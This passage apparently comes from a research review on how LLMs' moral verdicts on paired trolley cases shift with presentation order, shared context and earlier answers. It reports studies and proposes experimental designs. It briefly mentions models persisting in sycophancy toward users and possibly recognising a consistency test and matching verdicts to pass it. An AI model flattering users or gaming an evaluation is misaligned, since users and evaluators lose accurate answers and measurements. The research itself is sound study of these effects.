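Averaging hid these problems. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models produced a tidy ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. These average rankings matched none of the individual sets that the researchers had averaged. (The violations of physical care were also more severe than those of loyalty in every set, according to human raters, so the models may have been responding partly to severity.)

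Position affects joint judgments outside ethics too. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models compared pairs of chatbot replies and said which was better, or that they were equal. When the researchers swapped the two replies, the models kept their verdict 65 percent of the time on average, ranging from 31 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. So an experimenter who presents Switch and Push in one message needs to vary which comes first, as with sequential presentation.

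Wasson and colleagues' experiment also did not test whether joint presentation made the models' choices more or less coherent, because the models never judged the violations one at a time.

### Rating outcomes alone, in turn and together

None of these studies gives a model the same pair of moral cases in all three modes. The studies that compare modes instead use sums of money, feelings about social groups, a business plan and chatbot replies. We therefore have to infer from related results how the mode affects verdicts on paired moral cases.

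The most useful comparison comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). The researchers asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the outcomes under three conditions. In the first, each prompt contained one outcome. In the second, the model rated the outcomes one after another and could see its previous ratings. In the third, one prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model rated them together. The researchers ran each model 30 times in each condition.

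To summarise the ratings, they fitted a curve of this form, with separate values for gains and losses:

strength of feeling = β × (amount)^ρ

β is the strength of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ sets how quickly the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning twice as much feels twice as good, and if ρ is 0, wins of every size feel the same. The table gives the exponents for the gamble and for a second study, in which the outcomes were percentage changes in a stock's price. The middle column of figures converts the gambling exponents into the ratio of the rating for £10 to the rating for £1.

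| | Exponent, gambling | £10 compared with £1 | Exponent, stock trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome alone | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong | 0.26–0.43 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong | 0.98–0.99 |

When a model was given one outcome at a time, its ratings mostly reflected whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, but when it was given all of them, its ratings were nearly proportional to the money. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model relies on associations learned in training when it has nothing to compare, and calculates from the other amounts when it has them. This resembles evaluability in people, who also give more weight to a quantity when they can compare it with another.

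The models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw one outcome at a time. In the gambling study, joint presentation removed this difference for GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed it for Kimi K2.5. In stock trading, the difference was already gone when the models could see earlier ratings. It was also mostly absent when the models chose between a gamble and a sure sum, even when each choice had its own prompt. Making a choice requires comparing outcomes, as does answering "which is worse?", so a fresh context doesn't guarantee a judgment made without comparison.

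In the middle condition, runs differed widely, which the average exponent doesn't show. Some runs produced ratings almost proportional to the money, while others gave nearly every gain about the same rating. With all outcomes in one prompt, the runs fell into a few similar patterns. Plausibly, the first few ratings set the scale for the rest. A run that begins by rating a win of £1 at 45 has little room left to rate £10 higher, while one that begins at 5 has plenty. Marks and Vollberg didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a shared context can make answers more consistent within a conversation and less consistent between conversations. Similarly, when people chose between diverting the boxcar and dropping the man, comparison seems to have removed the middle position and divided the group.

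In the sequential condition, the researchers pasted the earlier questions and answers into a single message instead of sending successive turns, so it wasn't quite a conversation. In the gambling study, that message also included the model's earlier choices between gambles. The second rating follows only one earlier rating, so the average for this condition mixes ratings made with little comparison and ratings made with a lot. That alone might place the average between those of the other two conditions.

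Marks and Vollberg point out a different weakness in the joint condition. The model had to return a numbered list of 40 ratings, which may encourage it to spread them over the scale. The sequential condition kept the one-at-a-time format and still moved the exponent in the same direction, so format can't explain the whole change. Prompt length also differed, though it isn't obvious why a longer prompt would make ratings more proportional. The larger limitation is that only two models went through all three conditions.

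If the result extends to moral cases, it should matter most when the cases differ in how many people are saved. A model might rate saving five people and saving 100 almost equally good in separate prompts, but very differently in one prompt. Landy and colleagues' pairs, in which direct killing saves 100 people and indirect killing saves five, would be a good test. Presenting both cases together should then make the model rate direct killing more favourably, as it did with people.

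The result for ratings of money supports no such prediction about Switch and Push. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a model that gives more weight to numbers has no new reason to judge them differently. It might give both acts the same verdict because the numbers are equal, or it might distinguish them more sharply than before because the only remaining difference is how the victim dies.

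### Surveys, annotation and judging

Kreutner and colleagues used questions about attitudes to compare the three modes. They gave each of ten models a description of a real respondent to an American election survey and asked how warmly that person felt towards 16 social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeated this for 7,530 respondents, with three runs in each mode, and collected almost 11 million answers.

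For each demographic group, they measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match.

| Model | Separate | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.2 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
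| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 |

Nine of the ten models came closer to the real answers with sequential presentation than with separate presentation, and eight did so with joint presentation. The other two, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, did worse with joint presentation than with separate presentation. All the large models improved, but only modestly. The mode also made little difference to how accurately most models predicted individual respondents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average error was 17.9 points with separate questions and 17.7 with a battery.

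The survey is somewhat like a moral pair, since the model answers the same question about several different things. But Kreutner and colleagues compared the answers with human data, not with each other, so an improvement might mean that a simulated respondent's 16 answers were more consistent with each other, or only that they used more of the scale. The shared context may also have helped because real respondents answer such questions in one sitting.

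In the remaining comparisons, the model answers several questions about one thing, so a shared prompt gives it no second case to compare with the first. These comparisons can still show how much an answer changes when the model gives other answers alongside it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which four OpenAI models scored a business plan from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and finances. The models scored the criteria in ten separate prompts and in a single prompt, 30 times each way.

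The average score differed significantly between the two modes in 31 of 40 comparisons. The shifts were mostly small, with a median of about 3.5 points, but the largest was 15.3. The researchers measured the size of the difference between the two sets of scores but not its direction, so the measure doesn't show whether joint scoring brought the ten scores closer together.

The researchers then changed the order of the criteria in the joint prompt. For GPT-4o mini, scoring the plan's finances jointly instead of separately had shifted the score by only 0.2 points, but reordering the criteria shifted it by 11.8. Anyone who tested only the first order would have concluded that joint scoring makes no difference to this criterion.

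Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking for judgments separately rather than together made a clear difference only when the models had to give reasons. Their judge models compared pairs of chatbot replies on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, either all in one request or in five separate ones. The researchers scored the verdicts against human preferences with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie). When the models gave only verdicts, separate requests scored 0.2 points lower on average than a single request. When the models also had to write a reason before each verdict, separate requests scored 3.0 points lower, and all twelve models did worse.

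The models wrote reasons about twice as long in separate requests, averaging 65 words compared with 33. The loss may therefore come from the longer reasons rather than from the absence of the other criteria. Researchers who study moral judgment often ask a model to explain its verdict. If they ask for explanations in only one mode, they can't tell whether a difference between modes comes from the second case or from the explanation. If they ask for explanations in both, they should still check that the lengths are similar.

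## What an earlier answer does to a model's next one

When a model judges two cases in sequence, both the first case and the model's own verdict on it could affect how the model judges the second. An experimenter can separate these two influences by editing the conversation. She can delete the earlier answer, reverse it, attribute it to someone else, or replace the first case with unrelated text.

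Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with factual questions and opinion polls. None of the experiments below changes a model's verdict on one moral case and then asks about another, so we have to infer what they imply for Switch and Push.

### Showing a model its own answer

The simplest experiment asks the same question twice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked for a final answer. This second request either displayed the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place. It also gave the advice of another language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or consisted of another "xx". (The other model didn't exist. The researchers made up its advice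 and its accuracy.)

The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Invented cities, all kinds of advice | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The row without advice is the clearest comparison, because the model gets no new information between its two answers. The model sometimes changed its answer when the first one was hidden, through chance and small differences in the prompt, but never when it could see the first one. (The 12 percent is derived from the other averages.)

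Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was unjustified because the answer came from the same model with the same knowledge of the city. Without advice, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but exceeded it when the answer was visible.

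A model could produce this result by copying its earlier answer without considering the question again. To check for this, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers is even, a task it always gets right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its own correct ones, so it must have been processing the question. It kept the remaining quarter or so, although the invented advice sometimes supported the wrong answer.

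A model may be less likely to correct an inserted verdict on a moral case than an inserted wrong answer about which number is even. It can easily check whether a number is even, but it may have little confidence in any answer about whether to turn the switch. In the latitude experiment, the model changed its answer more often when its initial confidence was lower.

The second control used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so everything the model needed was in the context. The effect was about the same size as before. It should have been smaller if the model had kept its first answers only because text in the context outweighs what it learned in training.

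In the third control, which is the most relevant to paired cases, the researchers again displayed a first answer but told the model that a different model had given it. The effect disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency, but also suggest that the model may treat its own earlier answer as a sign of the evidence behind it. A drive for consistency could extend from Switch to Push, but the second explanation may not carry over to a new case, since evidence about one city's latitude is no evidence about another's.

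GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their earlier answers more often when those answers were visible to them. o1-preview reasons before it answers, so reasoning doesn't always remove the effect.

### Forcing the first answer to Yes or No

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether an answer to one question changes a language model's answer to a different one. All 22 models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal calculations. They ranged from 0.5 billion to about 73 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

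Armstrong chose 120 subjects in four categories: activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category had six yes-or-no questions. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is physically demanding. Taking every pair of the six questions in both orders gives 30 pairs for each subject, or 3,600 in all.

In each conversation, Armstrong told the model to answer as a random adult taking an opinion survey, using only the word Yes or No. Next came the first question, an answer that Armstrong had inserted as if the model had given it, and the second question. Armstrong ran each pair of questions once with Yes inserted and once with No. The two conversations were otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the inserted word. This separates self-commitment from the effect of having read an earlier question.

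Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds:

log-odds of Yes = ln(probability of Yes ÷ probability of No)

If Yes and No are equally likely, the log-odds are 0. They are positive when Yes is more likely and negative when No is. The *coupling* between two questions is the difference that the inserted answer makes:

coupling = (log-odds of Yes after an earlier Yes) − (log-odds of Yes after an earlier No)

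Suppose a model calls pushing permissible 40 percent of the time after a Yes to Switch and 20 percent of the time after a No. The log-odds are −0.41 and −1.39, so the coupling is their difference, 0.98.

A coupling of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises 0.99 only to 0.996. A researcher using log-odds can therefore detect an influence on an answer that is nearly certain either way, which counting verdicts would miss. Armstrong also reports how much the inserted word changed the probability of Yes. The average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and 71 points in the remaining one, the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

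### When an earlier Yes makes the next Yes less likely

Coupling is positive when a model's second answer moves towards its first, and negative when it moves away, as when an earlier Yes makes the next Yes less likely. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12 to 100 percent across models. It was below half in 15 of the 19 models that had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It was above half in all three *base models*, which had not had this training.

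Negative coupling can make sense, because for some pairs of questions different answers may be more consistent than matching ones. Someone who has just said that a tomato is a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable, and someone who calls most politicians honest may be less inclined to call them overpaid.

The meaning of the questions can't fully explain the coupling, though. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12 percent of pairs had positive coupling when the instructions described a survey respondent, and 81 percent did when the instructions described a helpful assistant. The questions were the same in both cases, so the logical support between their answers shouldn't have changed so much.

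Agreement on a moral pair could depend heavily on whether the coupling is positive or negative. Take the separate permission rates from the first section, 0.8 for Switch and 0.3 for Push, and suppose the model judges Switch first. If permitting Switch raises the log-odds of permitting Push by one unit and forbidding it lowers them by one, agreement rises from 0.38 to about 0.60. If the effects are reversed, agreement falls to about 0.20. With negative coupling, a shared context could therefore make a model distinguish the two cases more sharply than it does in fresh conversations.

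### The shared direction inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong recorded this list at the inserted answer, once for Yes and once for No, and subtracted one from the other. The difference shows what the answer changed inside the model. It is a *direction* in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

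Each question gives its own direction, and the more similar two questions' directions are, the more positive their coupling tends to be. For subjects that Armstrong had not used to set up the analysis, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. It remained positive after controlling for how similarly the two questions were worded.

Averaging the directions across questions gives a single direction shared across topics. Armstrong removed this direction throughout a band of layers by setting each token's position along it to the average for ordinary text. This left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75 percent in the instruction-tuned models.

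So little of the coupling remains because the shared direction carries most of the answer's influence, whatever the topic. Armstrong copied only the question-specific part of a direction from the Yes conversation into the No conversation, which reproduced at most 16 percent of the coupling. The removal also covers every token, including those of the second question, so it removes information that has already passed from the first answer to later tokens. Removing the direction only at the answer, in a single layer, left between 16 and 88 percent of the coupling.

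Armstrong concludes that the shared direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, as well as a record of its previous answer. Removing the direction changed how some models answered single questions with no earlier answer in context. Even with the least disruptive version of the procedure, Qwen3-1.7B reversed 40 percent of these answers and Qwen3-4B reversed 34 percent, though 16 of the 19 tuned models reversed no more than 10 percent.

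A model's apparent commitment to a view may therefore be partly an effect of having just said "Yes". To some extent, an earlier Yes also shifted the answer to a given second question the same way whichever question had come first. Such an effect on Push would depend on whether the experimenter asked if pushing is permissible or if it is wrong. But this effect can't fully explain the coupling, because the similarity between the two questions' directions also helped to predict it.

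Armstrong's questions are mostly about matters such as whether tofu is healthy. The closest to ethics are about whether most members of a profession are honest or trustworthy. The models answered in one word, and Armstrong switched off reasoning in those that offered it. A paragraph on why turning the switch is permissible would include reasons that might or might not apply to Push, but a one-word Yes includes none. Armstrong also inserted both answers regardless of what the model would have said. If a model nearly always permits turning the switch, its behaviour after a No will rarely matter in a real conversation.

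### Agreement through repetition

A language model's verdicts can agree more often in a shared context simply because it sometimes repeats its earlier answer. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a simple model of this, in which the second answer copies the first with probability r and is otherwise drawn independently, at the rate that applies when its question comes first.

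Let p again be the permission rate for Switch and q the rate for Push. Then:

agreement = r + (1 − r) × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

permission rate for Push after Switch = rp + (1 − r)q

With r = 0.6, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, agreement rises from 0.38 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.752. The permission rate for Push doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Out of 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Independent | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
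| Permits both acts | 24.0 | 57.6 |
| Permits only turning the switch | 56.0 | 22.4 |
| Permits only pushing | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Condemns both acts | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| Agreement | 38.0 | 75.2 |

These figures reflect the model copying its earlier answer without applying any moral principle, and it would copy just as readily if the second question had nothing to do with morality. The figures could easily be mistaken for evidence that comparing the cases had made the model more utilitarian.

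If a model tends to repeat its earlier answer, the order of the questions should change the permission rates but not how often the two answers agree. When Push comes first, the permission rate for Switch falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but agreement is still 0.752. Human surveys often show the same pattern. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50 percent of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did after a question about Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second. Yet the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was about 22 percent in both orders. Kang calls this regularity the QQ ("quantum question") equality because a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory predicts it. Earlier researchers found that it held approximately in 72 datasets.

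Repetition can produce the equality without quantum mathematics, but that doesn't show that repetition explains it in people. If it did, the second answer should also shift more when the two separate rates are further apart. Kang notes that the earlier research found almost no such relationship in human surveys (a correlation of 0.04).

The trolley experiment by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel doesn't fit the equality, since 88 percent of people gave Push and Switch the same verdict when Push came first, compared with 56 percent when Switch did. Kang also considers a version in which the chance of copying depends on the first answer. To match those two figures, people would have to copy a condemnation about 87 percent of the time and a permission about 21 percent of the time. These estimates are rough, because the groups were small and other cases came between Push and Switch, and they don't explain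 the asymmetry.

### Answers that hardly vary

Kang also tested a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions, mostly from opinion polls. For each pair, Kang inserted each possible answer to the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two answers to the second. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one option a probability above 99 percent in more than half of the measurements. Asking the model to play a survey respondent made little difference, as this was still true of seven of eight pairs.

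Kang warns against treating such probabilities like the spread of answers in a survey. A model that is almost certain of its answer will give it in nearly every run, so sampling it a hundred times adds little information. If it gives both cases the same answer when it judges them separately, its verdicts will agree almost perfectly whether or not it copies its earlier answer. If it gives them different answers, judging them in one context may flip the second answer in almost every run or in almost none, and neither result is close to a copying rate of 0.6.

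Other models show such certainty too. Across the 19 tuned models in Armstrong's data, two thirds of the second questions had an answer with a probability of at least 99 percent when the question was asked alone.

One of Kang's pairs also shows how little perfect agreement can reveal. The two answers matched every time in both orders. But when the first question of the pair came first, the model answered yes to both with a probability of 39 percent. In the reverse order, it always answered no to both. (These figures average two sets of prompts that used the letters A and B for the answers in opposite ways.)

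Kang also swapped which letter stood for which answer in 13 pairs, and in four of them this changed whether the answers satisfied the QQ equality. Someone testing Switch and Push with lettered options could therefore misread a model's preference for a letter as a moral judgment.

Kang's experiment doesn't estimate r, and copying may not be a good description of the one model Kang tested. In that same model, Armstrong found mostly negative coupling under survey instructions and mostly positive coupling under assistant instructions. Most of Kang's questions also weren't moral.

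### Carry-over in longer conversations

A model can also carry over a way of responding. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviours: refusing a request, giving false information (hallucination) and going along with a user's suggestion (sycophancy). They built conversations in which each question was similar to the one before and recorded whether the behaviour appeared in each reply.

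The measure of persistence is the sum of two probabilities: that a behaviour appears again after a reply that showed it, and that it stays absent after a reply that didn't. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. Subtracting 1 gives the difference between how often the behaviour appears after a reply that showed it and how often it appears after one that didn't. On one set of questions, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after any other reply, a gap of 57 points.

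The first column of figures in the table averages results from three open models. The second comes from a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers compared replies to the same question after different earlier replies.

| | Gap in ordinary conversations | Gap with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (two datasets) | 57 and 59 points | 17 and 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a right answer | 33 points | 20 points |
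| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 points | 13 points |
| Hallucination (two datasets) | 13 and 12 points | 3 and 3 points |

The second column is the better guide to the effect of an earlier answer, because neighbouring questions in the ordinary conversations were alike. A model may refuse two dangerous requests in a row because both are dangerous. The columns cover different sets of models, so the decrease is only approximate, but models probably kept refusing largely because the questions were similar.

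Even the second test doesn't isolate the effect of the previous reply. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the previous reply could differ between two conversations only if something earlier also differed, and that earlier difference might have affected both that reply and the next one. Armstrong's design avoids this problem by assigning the previous reply.

Simhi and colleagues found much weaker persistence when they shuffled the questions so that the conversation jumped between topics. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent context. But shuffling also separates similar questions, so persistence would have fallen even if earlier replies had no influence. Both explanations predict relatively strong persistence when Switch and Push are asked in a row, since two trolley cases are about as similar as consecutive questions can be.

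The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on hallucination and sycophancy. The gaps ranged from 2 to 23 points for GPT-5 and from −1 to 40 points for Claude. Both models showed the largest gap when a user suggested the right answer. None of these experiments involved moral verdicts, but a model that has just declined to judge Switch may well be more likely to decline to judge Push.

### Irrelevant text before a dilemma

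Text that contains no earlier question or answer can also change a moral judgment. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short personal stories before moral questions. Ten stories were pleasant (one described a picnic), ten were neutral and ten were unpleasant (one described a foul smell). The researchers removed stories of extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

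In one experiment, four models chose between two actions in short scenarios. Some choices were clear-cut, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In these cases, unpleasant stories reduced how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

That figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. Compared with neutral stories, the largest average drop in any model was only a little over 10 points. For Llama, pleasant and neutral stories also caused a drop, so most of the drop came from having any story before the scenario. Comparing a verdict on Push alone with one given after Switch has a similar problem, because the second prompt contains extra text as well as another moral case.

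The models also judged other people in everyday situations. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B was over 20 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong than with no story, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral one. The effects were smaller on longer posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where verdicts that everyone was at fault rose by at most about 7 points compared with no story. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect in either experiment, though unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut scenarios.

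Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them. Letting models reason first reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and took this into account when predicting what the user would do. It may have taken the question to be about how someone would act rather than how they should. This possible misreading is less of a concern in the experiments on judging other people.

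Shaw and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations, so the models had no earlier answers to be consistent with. Their results therefore suggest how Push could affect a model's verdict on Switch even if the model never gave a verdict on pushing. If reading an unpleasant case makes a model more disapproving, reading Push might lead it to condemn turning the switch.

Reading about a worse act could also have the opposite effect. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of how language models handle dilemmas about honesty, cites 1968 research by Parducci in which people judged a bad deed less severely when it followed a worse one. This contrast effect would make Switch seem more acceptable after Push, but in the trolley experiments people found it less acceptable. The models in *Think Before You Lie* judged each dilemma by itself, so the study doesn't show whether the contrast effect occurs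 in them.

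## Finding out what produces agreement in a shared context

Suppose a language model usually calls turning the switch permissible and pushing wrong when the two cases appear in separate conversations, but usually gives them the same verdict when they appear in the same conversation. At least four things could produce this change.

Reading Switch may increase the influence of a feature of Push that previously had little effect on the model's answer, such as the five people who will die if nobody acts. Mentioning a feature can greatly change a model's answers. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had a model simulate shoppers who were offered Coca-Cola at various prices. When the prompt also gave the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought the Coke whenever it cost no more than its competitor and refused it whenever it cost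 more. Real shoppers are less sensitive to price than that and also care about other things.

The model may instead stick to its first answer, so that if it permits killing one person to save five in the first case, it also does so in the second. Or it may repeat the same word regardless of the case, answering "yes" to Push because it has just answered "yes" to Switch. Both are forms of self-commitment, but only the first depends on the content of the earlier answer. Finally, the model may detect a test of its consistency and match its verdicts to try to pass.

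If a principle already guides the model's verdicts in separate conversations, judging the cases in a shared context should change little. For example, a model that permits any killing that saves more lives than it takes will permit both acts in separate conversations and in a shared one. Such a principle can explain why two verdicts agree, but not why they agree more often in a shared context.

Several of these explanations could be true of the same model, so an experiment should measure how much each one contributes.

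### Seven conditions

Every condition ends with the same question about Push, and the researcher records how often the model permits pushing. In the baseline, the model reads Push alone. The other six conditions put something before that question, and each can change the answer in two ways. A *shift* is a change from the baseline regardless of the earlier verdict. A *gap* is a difference between how often the model permits pushing after an earlier permission and after an earlier prohibition.

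| What the model reads before it judges Push | It notices a feature | It holds to its answer | It repeats a word | It recognises a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, without a verdict | Shift | No change | No change | Perhaps a shift |
| Switch and the model's own verdict | Shift | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Switch and an inserted verdict, either way | Shift, no gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Switch and another person's verdict, either way | Shift, no gap | No gap | Gap | Little or no gap |
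| An unrelated case and an inserted verdict, either way | No change | No change | Gap | No change |
| Switch, with both verdicts still to give | Shift | No change | No change | Shift, probably a large one |

A principle already at work predicts little or no change in any row.

The researcher can present Switch without a verdict by including its text and asking only about Push. A model that reasons before answering may still reach a verdict on Switch, so this condition works best with reasoning turned off.

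If the verdict on Switch is a single word, the context is the same whether the model or the researcher wrote it. Letting the model answer freely shows only how often each verdict occurs in practice. The two conditions differ when the model explains itself, because an argument about the number of lives also applies to pushing, while an appeal to side effects doesn't. A model that permits pushing much more often after explanations about the number of lives is probably carrying over a reason as well as a verdict.

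Inserting a longer answer is riskier, because the model may not treat it as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between things like indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted an answer as if the model had given it earlier, and asked for a final choice. In 28 percent of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted answer but did not identify it as foreign when asked. Differences in style mainly affected whether models recognised an insertion, and conflict with their own preference mainly affected whether they returned to that preference.

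An inserted verdict that the model would rarely give may have too little effect and make the gap look smaller than it is. A researcher can reduce this problem by inserting answers the model wrote in other conversations. If the model permits the switch 80 percent of the time, 500 conversations will supply about 100 prohibitions that it wrote itself.

When the verdict comes from another person, a gap could mean that the model is repeating a word or that it is deferring to that person. Attributing the verdict to a stranger rather than to the user helps, because models are more likely to humour the user. In the experiment on latitudes by Kumaran and colleagues, attributing the first answer to another model removed its effect, but a moral verdict may influence a model more than a guess about a city's latitude.

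In the last condition, the model knows that it must judge both cases, but it judges Push first, which excludes self-commitment.

### An invented example

Suppose the researcher obtains these results:

| What comes before Push | Rate of permitting Push |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| Switch, without a verdict | 0.45 |
| Switch, inserted permission | 0.75 |
| Switch, inserted prohibition | 0.20 |
| Unrelated case, inserted permission | 0.38 |
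| Unrelated case, inserted prohibition | 0.28 |

Reading Switch produces a shift of 0.15. Inserted verdicts on Switch produce a gap of 0.55, and the same verdicts on an unrelated case produce a gap of 0.10. So about 18 percent of the Switch gap would appear whatever the first case was about, and the remaining 0.45 depends on the verdict being about Switch. In log-odds, the gap is 2.48 for Switch and 0.45 for the unrelated case, which again gives a share of 18 percent.

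Compared with the text-only condition, which adds only Switch's text to Push, an inserted permission raises the rate by 0.30 and an inserted prohibition lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects are nearly equal. Compared with Push alone, the changes are a rise of 0.45 and a drop of only 0.10. Without the text-only condition, the researcher could easily and mistakenly conclude that permissions carry over far better than prohibitions.

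The two rates for the unrelated case average 0.33, close to the baseline, so the shift of 0.15 probably doesn't come from merely having another case in the context. It could come from noticing a feature or from recognising a test. Repeating a word probably accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.55 gap. The rest could come from holding to an answer or from recognising a test, and the verdicts attributed to a stranger would narrow this down. If they also opened a gap of 0.55, the model would be following the verdict on Switch regardless of who gave it. If they opened a gap of only 0.10, it would matter that the verdict was the model's own.

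These figures also give the rate of agreement. If the model permits the switch 80 percent of the time and its own verdicts have the same effect as inserted ones, its two verdicts agree in 76 percent of shared conversations, compared with 38 percent in separate conversations. If the text of Switch had the same effect but the verdict on it had none, they would agree 47 percent of the time, so most of the increase comes from the verdict.

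Detecting the smaller effects takes many conversations. With 100 in each condition, the gap of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the researcher couldn't distinguish it from no gap. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 0.04. Even then, the results describe only this pair of cases. If the model is nearly certain of its answers, as Kang found with opinion questions, the researcher will need to use log-odds to see any effect.

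### Changing the wording, the order and the pair

Changing the wording between questions can show more directly than an unrelated case whether a model is repeating its judgment or only its last word. The researcher asks whether turning the switch is permissible, and then whether pushing is wrong. A model that gives the same permissive judgment in both cases will answer "yes" and then "no", while a model that repeats its last word will answer "yes" twice. The gap may also be negative, as the coupling between answers often was in the models Armstrong tested.

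Reversing the order of the cases shows whether each one influences the judgment of the other. Reading Push first may lead the model to take account of the death in Switch, while reading Switch first would add nothing new to its judgment of Push. If the model is simply repeating its first answer, however, the rate of agreement should be the same in both orders.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two orders cancels carry-over only if the average carry-over is the same in both. Otherwise, half of the difference between the two carry-overs remains in the average. Carry-over that makes the two verdicts more alike can't meet this condition, because it raises the rate for one case and lowers it for the other.

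The example of repetition in the previous section shows how large the error can be. The permission rate for Switch minus the rate for Push is 0.5 among first answers and −0.1 among second answers. Averaging the two orders gives 0.2, less than half the difference among first answers, where nothing has carried over.

Researchers can't rely much on a statistical test to detect carry-over. Liu and Zhang took data from a real survey with a three-point scale, subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers, and found that the usual test did not detect the change. Researchers who study people may have to accept this uncertainty to keep their samples affordable. Those who study a language model can use first answers alone, since getting another only requires starting a new conversation.

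A researcher might test what the model carries over from Switch to Push by placing several short, unrelated questions between them, chosen so that the last answer before Push is "no". If the model is repeating recent words, that "no" should affect its answer to Push more than the earlier "yes" to Switch does. If it is holding to its answer about Switch, the earlier "yes" should still have an effect.

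Filler questions might also hide the connection between the cases, though they seem to have little effect on people. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments in which the same people answered two versions of a framing problem. Framing effects appeared even without filler or delay, and the paper found no convincing evidence that either made the test more useful. Filler may affect a model even less, because the first case remains in its context word for word.

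The researcher should also include pairs that ought to receive different verdicts under any reasonable principle. For example, Switch could appear with a case in which the main track is empty, so turning the switch would kill one person and save nobody. If permitting Switch makes the model more willing to permit this killing, carry-over is increasing agreement but reducing consistency. If Switch instead makes the number of lives at stake more salient, the model should distinguish the cases more sharply. A model that recognises a test might do either, depending on whether it infers that the test rewards matching verdicts or applying a single principle.

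### Guessing the purpose of the test

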